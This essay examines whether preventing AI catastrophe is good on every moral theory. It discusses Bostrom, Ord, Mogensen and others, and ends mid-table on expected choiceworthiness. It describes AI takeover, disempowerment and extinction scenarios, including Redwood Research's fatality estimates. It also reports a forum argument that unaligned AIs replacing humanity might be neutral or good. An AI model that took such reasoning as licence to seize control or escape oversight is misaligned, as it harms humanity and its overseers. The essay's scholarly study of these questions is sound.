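# Is preventing AI catastrophe good on every moral view? The argument from robustness under moral uncertainty

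## The claim that avoiding AI catastrophe is good on almost every moral view

The robustness argument starts from the claim that preventing a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as the death of everyone or the permanent loss of human control over the future, is good on nearly every plausible moral theory. It concludes that prevention is a safe priority for someone who does not know which of those theories is true. The argument is attractive because philosophers have long disagreed about moral theory. If the rival theories agree that preventing AI catastrophe is good, people who must make decisions about AI need not wait for philosophers to resolve that disagreement.

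### Existential catastrophe and its AI forms

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition excludes a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012, published in *Global Policy* in 2013) kept the idea but reworded it, defining an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. "Premature" matters because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the physics of the universe means that humanity will go extinct eventually anyway. Toby Ord's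 *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, which could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

An AI catastrophe is an existential catastrophe caused by advanced AI. The simplest form is extinction. In Bostrom's 2002 example, the makers of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

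A second form is takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, limits the term to cases where misaligned AIs seize effectively all power by means other than honest trade with humans. Misaligned AIs here are systems that act egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other human group controls. A takeover could happen without causing human extinction. The author guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, in expectation, and would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so these figures deserve little weight.

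Another possible catastrophe is lasting disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define as humanity's permanent loss of both meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. People might still live in material comfort. Disempowerment also wouldn't require a coup, since institutions could hand decisions to AI one by one until nobody could reverse the arrangement. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine a superintelligence that preserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans conserve giant pandas, in a future that otherwise has almost no value.

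People blur these outcomes in everyday talk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when AI researchers and executives give their "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of catastrophe, some mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. Two people can therefore agree that doom would be bad, and even on its probability, while thinking of different events.

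Bostrom's definition also contains a moral judgement, at least for outcomes in which some intelligence survives. By "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, because he thinks biological species is probably not what matters. AIs that killed every human being and built their own civilisation would presumably be Earth-originating intelligence too. Whether their rise counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on the second half of the definition, which concerns whether what they go on to do is desirable. Bostrom's example of an undesirable future is a rich machine civilisation with no consciousness in it. Greaves draws the converse conclusion that, from an impartial standpoint, AIs could replace humans without catastrophe if they shared the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Even a takeover by unfeeling machines might not be a catastrophe if the machines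 then created great numbers of beings with good lives.

### Moral theories, and being unsure between them

A moral theory is an account of what makes acts right or wrong. Most theories include an axiology, which ranks outcomes as better or worse. The total view, a well-known axiology, ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, regardless of whose it is. Many theories add duties, rights and prohibitions that can forbid an act even when it would bring about the best outcome.

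Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, rather than about the facts. Two people may agree on the chance that AI will kill everyone and on how many people would otherwise have lived, but still disagree about whether it is a loss if future people are never born. More evidence about AI would not settle that disagreement.

### How the claim took shape

Bostrom's 2002 paper ends with a rule he named maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. The 2012 paper restates it almost word for word as a rule for "impersonal moral action", or action out of concern for humankind as a whole. Bostrom contrasts maxipok with maximin, a rule of extreme caution that selects the act with the best worst case. Because nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, a follower of maximin would have to plan for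 the end of the world, and Bostrom remarks that we ought then to start partying.

His main case for maxipok rests on assumptions close to the total view: lives usually have positive value, the values add up, and a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person exists yet. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length are at stake. He then asks how extinction looks to people who reject those assumptions. He briefly considers several outlooks, including loyalty to the shared human project, respect for people's preferences and duties to ancestors, and finds that they "concur in their support for existential-risk mitigation."

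The robustness argument grew out of that remark, which Bostrom qualified from the start. He writes in both papers that maxipok is "at best" a rule of thumb, since there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. In 2012 he adds that the badness of a catastrophe, and the priority of preventing it, may vary substantially between moral theories. As an example of a dissenter, he cites the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks it largely does not matter when humans go extinct, so long as it is not too soon. It is also not a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad, since one could be beneficial if it prevented another that was otherwise certain and would have been worse.

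Ord made the agreement among theories much more prominent. The introduction to *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin 2017), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says he believes the welfare of future generations should be "our number one moral concern" whatever one's moral framework. In the interview itself, Ord is more guarded, saying that reasons from many ethical traditions "converge" on the judgement that the destruction of humanity would be among the very worst things that could happen. Even if an outcome is among the worst possible, preventing it need not be everyone's first task, for instance if little can be done about it.

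In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, Ord later discussed his book and described a "cluster of justifications", saying that a person who accepts any one of them has reason to care. This is a good way to persuade an audience whose members hold different moral views. But a single person who is torn between views still needs a way to get from "each view I take seriously supports this" to "I should act".

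### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. On each plausible moral theory, an AI catastrophe is bad.
2. For someone who is unsure which theory is true, such agreement is a reason to prevent the catastrophe.
3. The actions available to us do make the catastrophe less likely.
4. Those actions cost little by the lights of any plausible theory.
5. Therefore, taking those actions is a safe priority for someone who is unsure which theory is true.

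"Safe" here means that the person will have little to regret whichever theory turns out to be correct.

Premise 1 becomes trivially true if we rule out theories as implausible because they welcome extinction, or if we define catastrophe as bad. In 2002 Bostrom did something like the latter for sudden extinction. He implicitly assumed that being alive is not worse than not existing, and said that if Schopenhauer was right to think otherwise, voluntary extinction would not count as a disaster. By 2012 he had changed the convention to count every premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theories of value would rate as relatively benign. That makes premise 1 a substantive claim that could be false. Greaves calls it controversial whether premature human extinction would be bad at all. Some of the doubt comes from disputes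 about possible future people and about how to weigh suffering against happiness, and some comes from the harm that humans do to other animals. She also notes that people who doubt that extinction is bad would probably still count a permanent, technologically enabled tyranny as a catastrophe. This is why careful versions of the argument cover only *nearly* every theory, and why it matters which catastrophe is in question.

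Bostrom supports premise 2 with a simple model. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effect. If you are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but sure that losing it would not be good, you have a reason to prefer that the event not happen, even though it may turn out not to be bad. This reasoning seems sound, but it depends on your being sure that the loss would not be good. Once you give some credence to a theory on which it would be good, you have to weigh that theory against the others, and the model doesn't include a method for doing so. Bostrom thinks it is clear that we should take moral uncertainty into account, but he considers exactly how to do so an open question.

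Premise 3 is an empirical claim, so moral agreement cannot support it. Bostrom says that there is no known solution to the problem of minimising existential risk, and he warns that clumsy attempts by imperfect institutions could easily increase it. Premise 4 concerns two kinds of downside. The first is the loss of whatever else the money and effort would have achieved. The second is any wrong that the action itself involves, such as coercion, which may be irrelevant on one moral theory and decisive on another.

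### Sign, size and priority

Calling the prevention of AI catastrophe "good" can mean three things: that it is good rather than bad or neutral (sign), that it is very good (size), or that it is better than the other things one could do with the same resources (priority). Premise 1 supports only the claim about sign.

Suppose an action lowers the chance of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million. On the total view, with Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, the action is worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or a hundred million lives in expectation. On a simple person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people. If that view counts only the eight billion or so people alive today, the same action is worth 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 80 lives. The action is good on both views,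 but its value is more than a million times greater on the total view.

Suppose, for illustration, that the same money could save 1,000 people from malaria for certain. If we ignore the knock-on effects of saving them, reducing the risk does a hundred thousand times as much expected good as the malaria programme on the total view, but less than a twelfth as much on the person-affecting view. If the money reduced the risk by more than one in eight million, prevention would be better on both views. Agreement about which action should take priority can therefore depend on how much the available actions achieve as well as on moral theory.

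Bostrom calls existential risk reduction a dominant priority in many moral theories that add up value across lives, and "a very important concern" in many others. Its importance also depends on what one expects of the future. Ord says he would not be that concerned about existential risk if every trend pointed towards a dreary future with hardly any value in it.

### The catastrophe and the measures against it

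Premises 3 and 4 are about actions. Governments and companies can fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They can improve security to prevent powerful systems from being stolen or escaping their operators' control. They can also delay the most capable systems or negotiate international agreements to limit them. Someone who thinks extinction is the worst outcome imaginable may still reject one or more of these actions.

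The clearest case in Bostrom's work concerns nanotechnology. In 2002 he argued that if a state refused to regulate a technology that would very probably destroy humankind, other states should be ready, as a last resort, to use pre-emptive force against it, despite the usual prohibition on violating sovereignty. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill innocent people can share his horror at human extinction and still oppose the strike.

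Other disagreements are about consequences. In the same paper, Bostrom favours getting superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers and its own dangers must be faced eventually. But MacAskill and Assadi list international agreements on AI regulation and caps on computing power among the ways to give humanity time to deliberate. They also argue that maxipok can recommend harmful choices, even where an action does reduce existential risk. Some protective measures also create the kind of danger they are meant to remove. Bostrom concedes that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone in the world would, without adequate safeguards, carry a serious existential risk of permanent repression.

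We therefore need to check the premises separately for each measure. Alignment research seems at first to come closest to meeting premise 4, because it coerces nobody and its main drawback is that it uses money and talent that could have gone elsewhere. A worldwide ban on training large AI systems, enforced by inspectors and sanctions, is much harder to justify on all the moral theories at once.

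## Why different moral theories condemn an AI catastrophe, and whether they condemn the same event

Premise 1 of the robustness argument holds that an AI catastrophe is bad on each plausible moral theory, but the theories differ on why. Some condemn it because future lives would never begin, others because it would kill people alive today or end something worth keeping. These reasons differ in weight and in what they require of people. A reason to prevent the catastrophe applies to anyone who could help, whoever is responsible for the danger, while a ban on causing it applies only to those whose own actions might bring it about. Such a ban matters a great deal to a company building advanced AI, but it gives a charitable donor little guidance on where to send money.

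### The loss of future lives

The best-known argument about how bad extinction would be comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a passage of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that Bostrom quotes at length, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but he believes the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

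With today's population of about eight billion, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the larger one would also kill the remaining 80 million. Anyone who counts only the dead must think the step from peace to the smaller war is 99 times as bad as the step from the smaller war to extinction. Parfit thinks the second step is worse because he also counts the future that extinction would prevent. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

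Bostrom estimates that loss at 10<sup>16</sup> lives, counting only biological humans who stay on Earth. If people settle the accessible universe, he gives a lower bound of 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life. If most future minds run on computers, the bound rises to 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience, or about 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. Someone who gives that last estimate a 1% chance of being right should still expect 10<sup>50</sup> lives, far more than the Earthbound figure. So on the total view, nearly all the lives that extinction prevents may be those of minds that are not biologically human, which becomes important when AI is the cause.

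The total view draws no fundamental distinction between causing a loss and letting it happen, so these numbers support a duty to prevent such losses. Ord shares this conclusion and says the long-term future moves him most, but the version of the argument that multiplies a tiny chance by 10<sup>30</sup> people has always struck him as a bit like a trick. He compares it to a proof that zero equals one, which convinces nobody even though nobody can find the faulty step.

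The total view also condemns extinction only if the lost future would have been good on balance, counting animals as well as humans. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) considers how animals could change the result. Populations of land vertebrates have shrunk by an average of 28% in about forty years. If humans died out and wildlife recovered, a limited number of rich human lives might give way to a far larger number of animal lives that are barely worth living. On the total view, enough of those animals would outweigh the humans. This is an instance of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

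Farming may also count against human survival. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, and many people believe that such birds have lives worse than nothing, although Mogensen also cites authors who have reviewed the conditions and disagree. He discusses a version of the total view that would weaken the objection. It gives each life a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), where *a* measures higher goods such as understanding and *b* measures simpler pleasures and pains. Each number is totalled separately, and the outcome with the higher *a* total is better, with *b* used only to break ties. A human life at (1, 0) together with *n* chickens at (0, −1) comes to (1, −*n*), which is better than an empty world at (0, 0) however large *n* is. A serious drawback of this view is that no amount of simple pain could outweigh even a little of the higher goods.

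These calculations concern human extinction in general. They apply to only some AI catastrophes, because an AI that stripped the Earth for materials would kill the animals along with the people.

### Other ways of ranking populations

Several rivals to the total view also rank outcomes by welfare. Mogensen finds that whether extinction is bad on these views depends on facts that few people have in mind when they call it bad.

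Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of each life before adding the results. With a critical level of 10, a life at 30 improves the world by 20, while a life at 4 makes it worse by 6, even though that life is worth living for the person who has it. This avoids the repugnant conclusion because a huge population of lives below the critical level has a negative total.

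It also changes which futures look disastrous. The economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulated minds, made by scanning human brains, in which copies that exist for minutes or hours do most of the work. If a billion such copies each had a lifetime welfare of 1, they would add a billion units of value on the total view and subtract nine billion on the critical-level view. Mogensen concludes that Hanson's future looks like a moral catastrophe on the critical-level view, while a total utilitarian might rate such an outcome very highly.

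Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare, so the value of new lives depends on everyone else who ever exists. Suppose history so far consists of a hundred creatures with welfare of −5. Adding a hundred more at −2 raises the average to −3.5, so average utilitarianism counts this as an improvement even though every new life is worse than nothing. Mogensen thinks our own position could be similar, because the vast majority of creatures in the Earth's history have been wild animals, and there is some reason to fear that their lives were bad on average. Human survival would then be desirable because it raises the average, which is a reason hardly anybody would give for it. Discovering life on other planets might change the verdict, because those creatures count toward the average too.

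Theories that give weight to distribution tend to imply a lower value for the future than the total view does. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, so they count a life at −10 welfare as more bad than a life at +10 is good. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself face a stranger problem, because each new generation brings new inequalities. If they measure inequality by summing the gaps between every pair of people, it would be lowest if nobody else were born.

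Egalitarians can avoid this by also counting equality as good. In an example from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, a population with one person at welfare level 10 and 999 people at level 20 contains 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones. Mogensen still finds the assumptions behind the pessimistic argument credible for someone who already accepts this kind of egalitarianism. But those assumptions needn't settle the overall verdict, because egalitarians can value welfare too.

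Perfectionism is the view that value lies in excellence, for instance in art, science or sport, whether or not it makes anyone happier. Parfit thought perfectionism favoured humanity's survival because the highest achievements would come in future centuries. Mogensen is less sure, because he follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka in thinking it more plausible to average excellence across people than to add it up. Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped directing after *Apocalypse Now*, and a species might similarly do better to end early than to continue in comfortable decline.

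A perfectionist who cares about the average level of human achievement could think disempowerment worse than extinction. If machines kept people safe and entertained but left them nothing difficult to do, each further generation would lower the average. On the total view, those people's comfortable lives would be a reason to prefer disempowerment.

### Projects, inheritances and things worth keeping

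Many people who dread human extinction have no theory about how to add up welfare. Of the five reasons Ord gives for preventing existential catastrophe, only the harm to people alive at the time and the loss of the future are mainly about how lives go. The others are duties to past generations, the virtues of a civilisation, and humanity's possible significance in the cosmos.

The argument from the past starts from Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations. Ord says that without the innovations earlier people handed down, we could not make even a crude iron shovel. We cannot return the benefit to the dead, so we owe it to the next generation instead. If we failed to pass it on, we would be the first to do so in 10,000 generations. Bostrom likewise suggests that there may be custodial duties to carry humanity's inheritance safely to our descendants. Such duties require us to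 prevent a catastrophe as well as to avoid causing one, just as a trustee who stands by while the estate burns down has failed even if somebody else lit the fire. It is less clear how strong the duty is, and nothing suggests that it grows in proportion to the number of future lives.

In a passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Robert Adams describes the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects" that people generally share. It includes the search for a better society, scientific and artistic traditions, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. Adams thinks that people owe this project some loyalty, and that even visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect. He values continuity, so on his view even a future full of happiness could be a loss if it had no connection with what came before.

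Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argues that people depend on the future more than they realise. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their deaths. He also imagines a world in which everyone has become infertile, so that nobody dies early but no more people are born. In both cases, he expects much of what people now do to lose its point. This is obvious for cancer research, but he thinks it would also be true of many activities without such a distant goal. If he is right, people now alive have a strong reason to prevent extinction even if it would happen after their time. But part of the harm he describes depends on people expecting extinction, so a sudden AI takeover that nobody foresaw would end their projects without first making them seem pointless.

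A related position begins with the value of things that already exist. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a form of conservatism that favours keeping a valuable thing over replacing it with something better. Johann Frick has applied the idea to humanity, whose intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities make it valuable in itself. As Mogensen explains, this accounts for why many people want the species to survive into the distant future but feel no need for it to be as large as possible. It also supports a duty to prevent catastrophe, because caring about a valuable thing includes protecting it from threats one did not create.

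Mogensen doubts that the conservative case is as strong as its defenders suggest. Cohen thought the conservative attitude was appropriate only towards things that are valuable on the whole, and humanity may not be. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. If humanity's continued existence would involve so much suffering that a total utilitarian recommended extinction, that would also be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole.

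Conservatives also have their own reasons for doubt. Over the last 500 years, vertebrate species have died out at rates at least as high as those of the five great mass extinctions. Writers on AI risk sometimes warn that a superintelligence could be to humans what humans are to other species. Someone who thinks species and ecosystems are worth conserving for their own sake might take that comparison as an indictment of humanity.

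Ord's argument from virtue treats humanity as a single agent with a character. If the species can expect to last about a million years, it is roughly a fifth of the way through its life, like an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble. Thinking only two elections ahead is like a person planning only for the next eight hours. *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ord allows that civilisational virtues might have fundamental moral significance, or might only be a useful way to diagnose weaknesses. On the second reading, they don't give a separate reason to think extinction bad, because recklessness is a vice on account of what it endangers, and some other theory has to explain why that matters.

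The argument from cosmic significance appeals to rarity, since Earth may be the only place in the universe with life, or with intelligence or consciousness. Ord distinguishes these versions only in passing, but the difference matters in an AI catastrophe. If every human died, the universe would still have life as long as bacteria survived, and intelligence and perhaps consciousness as long as the machines did.

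### Killing, contracts and religious duties

A defender of individual rights can condemn an AI catastrophe without any view about the value of the future. If it kills people, it violates each victim's right not to be killed. Bostrom offers two analogies, which support different duties. The first supports a duty not to cause extinction. If a small genocide is wrong and a larger one is no less wrong, then omnicide, the killing of everyone, is presumably wrong too. The second supports a duty to prevent extinction. If there is a moral reason to prevent a natural disaster that would kill a few people, and a stronger reason when it would kill more, there should be a still stronger reason to prevent one that would kill everybody. But this reason depends on the number of deaths, so somebody who believes only in rights against being killed need not accept it.

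Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this view to human extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She does not count the lives that never begin as a wrong, because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to object. She also does not count the loss of civilisation or rational life in itself. On her account, extinction wrongs people through the pain and early death of those it kills and the distress of those who know it is coming. An AI that killed everyone would therefore wrong its victims terribly, but extinction would wrong no one if everyone freely chose to have no children and was content with the result.

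Religious views add another prohibition. Bostrom says that if God made the world and the human species, He might be displeased to see people destroy His work through malice or neglect. A believer could still welcome an apocalypse that God brought about, perhaps as a just punishment. Bostrom thinks this is no reason to relax precautions, which could hardly thwart God and would work only against disasters with other causes.

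### One word for several events

The theories discussed so far mostly agree that extinction caused by AI would be bad, at least on some assumptions about the future. They agree less about other kinds of AI catastrophe.

Bostrom lists four classes of existential catastrophe. Humanity may go extinct early. It may survive but never reach technological maturity, which is roughly the most advanced technology that is feasible. It may reach maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed, which Bostrom calls "flawed realization". Or it may mature well and later come to ruin. Moral judgement enters Bostrom's definition with the last two classes. A future is "dismally" flawed, for example, if it contains only a small part of the value it could have had.

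Many of the AI catastrophes that worry people are flawed realisations, in which AIs take control, technology advances and the future then goes badly. By "badly", a utilitarian means that there is far less wellbeing than there could have been, while a perfectionist means that there is far less excellence. Each uses their own values to decide what counts as a flawed realisation, so they are almost bound to agree that flawed realisations are bad.

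Let *C*(*T*) be the set of futures that are catastrophes by the standards of theory *T*. Then "*C*(*T*) is bad according to *T*" is true of every theory, and for flawed realisations it is true by definition. To act on this agreement, a person needs a set of futures *E* that falls inside *C*(*T*) for all, or nearly all, of the theories she takes seriously. The first statement doesn't guarantee that such a set exists, or that the futures in it are likely enough to worry about.

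Sometimes the same future is a catastrophe on one theory and a success on another. Bostrom mentions in a note that, if relieving wild animals' suffering is important, a mature civilisation that never did so could count as a flawed realisation. Someone who values wild nature as it is might instead see disaster in a civilisation that had redesigned every habitat to remove predators and disease. A policy that made one of these futures less likely could easily make the other more likely.

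Bostrom regards some such judgements as uncontroversial. His example is a small human population that lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers that nobody uses. It is hard to think of a serious theory on which this would be a good use of humanity's potential. But the theories overlap less than the word "catastrophe" suggests.

### AI systems that flourish after humanity

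This problem applies even to extinction. Anyone can tell whether humans are gone, but what comes next also matters. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an asteroid would leave the universe without a civilisation, whereas unaligned AIs would probably go on to build one. Suppose they did, and it contained vast numbers of conscious beings with excellent lives.

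*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* describes a 2018 piece by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, on whether an unaligned AI might be valuable by its own standards and even by ours. Christiano was wary of the thought that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever they choose to do. In a passage that the Forum post quotes, he says that this thought comes from comparing AIs to children, and that it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations. One can imagine automated children who spread through space and make their own strange art, but one can just as easily imagine an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space and does something like maximising its profits.

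*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that a being with odd goals can still have a good life. A person who longs for a luxury watch gets real satisfaction from it, and a conscious machine might get as much satisfaction from making paperclips. The author expects AIs to be conscious. Octopuses and humans are widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, which suggests that consciousness is not a rare accident. The author also expects AIs that learn from human writing to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable.

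Human control, by contrast, might not produce much of what utilitarians want. Few people are total utilitarians, and the author expects most people to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. Many would rather leave land wild than cover it with computers full of happy minds. The post concludes that alignment work is "plausibly approximately neutral" on the total view, though it is clearly good for people alive today and for human survival.

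The reply shows that alignment with human wishes differs from value on the total view, but its estimate of neutrality is much weaker. Consciousness alone does not give a life positive value on the total view, because a conscious being can suffer, and a being that acts on its preferences may still have a miserable life. Being unsure whether something is good or bad also differs from thinking that it hardly matters.

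Suppose a future under human control would contain 10<sup>16</sup> good lives, and a future under AI control *s* times as many lives of the same quality. Leaving aside the people whom the AIs kill, replacing humans with AIs would lose (1 − *s*) × 10<sup>16</sup> lives. If the AIs have no experiences at all, *s* is 0 and the loss is as great as if an asteroid had killed everyone. If *s* is 0.9, the loss is still 10<sup>15</sup> lives, and if *s* is 1.1, there is a gain of 10<sup>15</sup>. For someone who thinks 0.9 and 1.1 equally likely, the change is neutral in expectation, but even slight evidence in either direction would make replacement the most important factor in the calculation.

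Other theories have different criteria for successors. Mogensen notes that what should count as human survival depends on why one cares about it. A conservative will probably count only beings who resemble present people in mind and body, not radically alien descendants. Someone who cares about which values govern the future may accept any amount of change, as long as it comes about through steps people could endorse. Ord is closer to the second position. He speaks of humanity "or our rightful heirs", and would include AIs that could fulfil our potential but not successors with little value.

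It helps to compare three cases. In the first, conscious AIs kill everyone and then flourish. In the second, people freely stop having children, live out comfortable lives and leave the world to the same AIs. In the third, AIs that are not conscious hold power forever and keep a modest human population in comfort.

| View | AIs kill everyone, then flourish | People die out by choice, AIs flourish | Unconscious AIs rule, humans live in comfort |
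|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Good if the AIs' lives are good and numerous enough | Better still, since nobody dies early | Very bad compared with what was possible |
| Conservatism about humanity | Bad: a valuable thing ends | Bad for the same reason | Much less bad: humanity survives |
| Rights against being killed | Gravely wrong | No right violated | Wrong only if the AIs violated rights to take or keep power |
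| Adams's shared project | Bad, even if the AIs keep some of our culture | Depends on whether the AIs continue the project | Probably bad: people no longer direct the project |

No column contains a verdict of "bad" from every view. Agreement is much firmer about a different event, in which AIs kill everybody and leave no conscious beings behind. That event would prevent the future lives, end humanity and its projects, and violate everyone's right not to be killed. The argument from robustness is strongest for this event. It weakens as the successors become more like people, and as the catastrophe becomes more comfortable for those who live through it.

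### How many people hold these views

The robustness argument is about plausible theories, and a theory's plausibility shouldn't be judged by counting its supporters. Bostrom gives public opinion a separate role when he considers the view that informed democratic deliberation should determine policy. He says this view provides a case for reducing existential risk if most people would come to favour it after reflection.

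Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's comparison on 2,507 people from the British and American public and from among British students. The participants thought that human extinction would be bad and that people should prevent it. The researchers then asked them to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the population and one that kills everyone. In the basic version, only about 23% thought, as Parfit did, that the difference in badness between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the one that kills 80%.

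The share rose when the researchers changed the question. It was about 44% when the victims were zebras, and about 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing them. When the researchers drew attention to the long-term consequences, it reached about 50%. When participants read that any survivors would go on to build a future better than today's in every conceivable way, about 77% agreed with Parfit. Most people seem to attend first to the immediate deaths and to think about the lost future only when prompted. The results support the claim that people widely agree extinction is bad, but not that they agree on how bad it is, since the share who thought it uniquely bad more than tripled when the description changed.

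In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 32% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards deontology, the family of theories that gives duties and prohibitions a basic role. About 31% favoured consequentialism, on which only outcomes ultimately matter, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. An argument that worked only for consequentialists would therefore leave out most of the profession. But we can't infer views on extinction from these figures, because a deontologist may accept the total view about which outcomes are best, and a consequentialist may reject it.

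If many careful people still believe a theory after hearing the objections, that is a reason not to dismiss it. It is a weaker reason when the supporters all share the same blind spot or have never considered the hard cases. Mogensen describes a study he ran with Caviola and others, which asked people without training in philosophy to compare populations. They tended to judge it good to add people with lives of negative welfare if this raised the average, even when the new lives came close to the worst suffering imaginable. Most specialists in population ethics find that judgement extremely implausible. When the researchers put the principle abstractly, laypeople tended to call adding such lives undesirable, but only mildly, with a mean answer of 3.31 on a scale where 1 meant very bad and 4 meant neither good nor bad.

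## How agreement among theories becomes a reason to act under moral uncertainty

Someone who believes that an AI catastrophe would be bad on nearly every plausible moral theory still needs a rule for turning that belief into a decision. Premise 2 of the robustness argument assumes that such a rule exists. Philosophers have proposed several, and how much weight near-agreement among theories should have depends on which rule is right.

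### Dominance, and how easily it fails

The least controversial rule is dominance, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) state in *Moral Uncertainty* in terms of choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong the reasons for it are on that theory. A person's credence in a theory is how likely she thinks it is to be true, from 0 to 1. If option A is more choiceworthy than option B on some of the theories she gives credence to, and equally choiceworthy on all the others, she should prefer A.

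Bostrom's biodiversity case fits this rule. If losing some biodiversity might be bad and surely wouldn't be good, avoiding the loss is better on some theories and no worse on the rest. A decision-maker needs very little information to apply the rule, because it doesn't matter whether her credence in the value of biodiversity is 0.9 or 0.01, or how the loss compares with what matters on other theories.

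But avoiding the loss in Bostrom's case requires no sacrifice, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe takes money and talent that could be used elsewhere. MacAskill and his colleagues discuss the same problem with an argument for vegetarianism. Some philosophers had argued that eating vegetables dominates eating meat, because eating vegetables is certainly permissible and eating meat may be wrong. But if animals don't matter morally, the pleasure of the meal makes eating meat the better choice. MacAskill and his colleagues conclude that once we count all the reasons for action, the dominance argument "will almost never apply." It also fails for a donor who gives any credence to a theory on which her money does more good elsewhere, even if that theory also counts the catastrophe as terrible.

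Dominance also fails if even one theory counts the catastrophe as an improvement, and Mogensen cites several philosophers who take that possibility seriously. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people, or no more conscious life at all. Todd May thinks the torment people inflict on animals is a reason to take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. A person who finds such views very unlikely still can't use dominance, because even a credence of one in a thousand blocks it. She would have to be certain the views are false, which is hard to justify when careful philosophers defend them.

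So dominance does not settle the choice when an act is good on nearly every theory but bad on one. The person then needs another rule that weighs the theories against each other.

### Weighing theories by credence and stakes

The best-known rule of that kind is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of Julia, who is tempted to speed round a blind corner. She thinks it unlikely that anyone is crossing the road, but she should slow down because hitting someone would be far worse than arriving late. They argue that a small chance of doing something gravely wrong should count in the same way when the uncertainty is moral.

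To apply the rule, we multiply an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the person's credence in that theory and add up the results:

EC(*A*) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) + *p*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>2</sub>(*A*) + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>*C*<sub>n</sub>(*A*)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the credence in theory *i*, and *C*<sub>i</sub>(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* on that theory. The person should choose the option with the highest total.

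Suppose a donor can fund either work that makes an AI catastrophe less likely or a global health programme. She divides her credence between the total view, a person-affecting view and a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness. The scores below are invented. *X* stands for how bad preventing an AI catastrophe is on the suffering-focused view, since a great deal of suffering may continue if humanity survives.

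| Theory | Credence | Preventing catastrophe | Health programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.6 | +100 | +1 |
| Person-affecting view | 0.3 | +5 | +10 |
| Suffering-focused view | 0.1 | −*X* | +10 |

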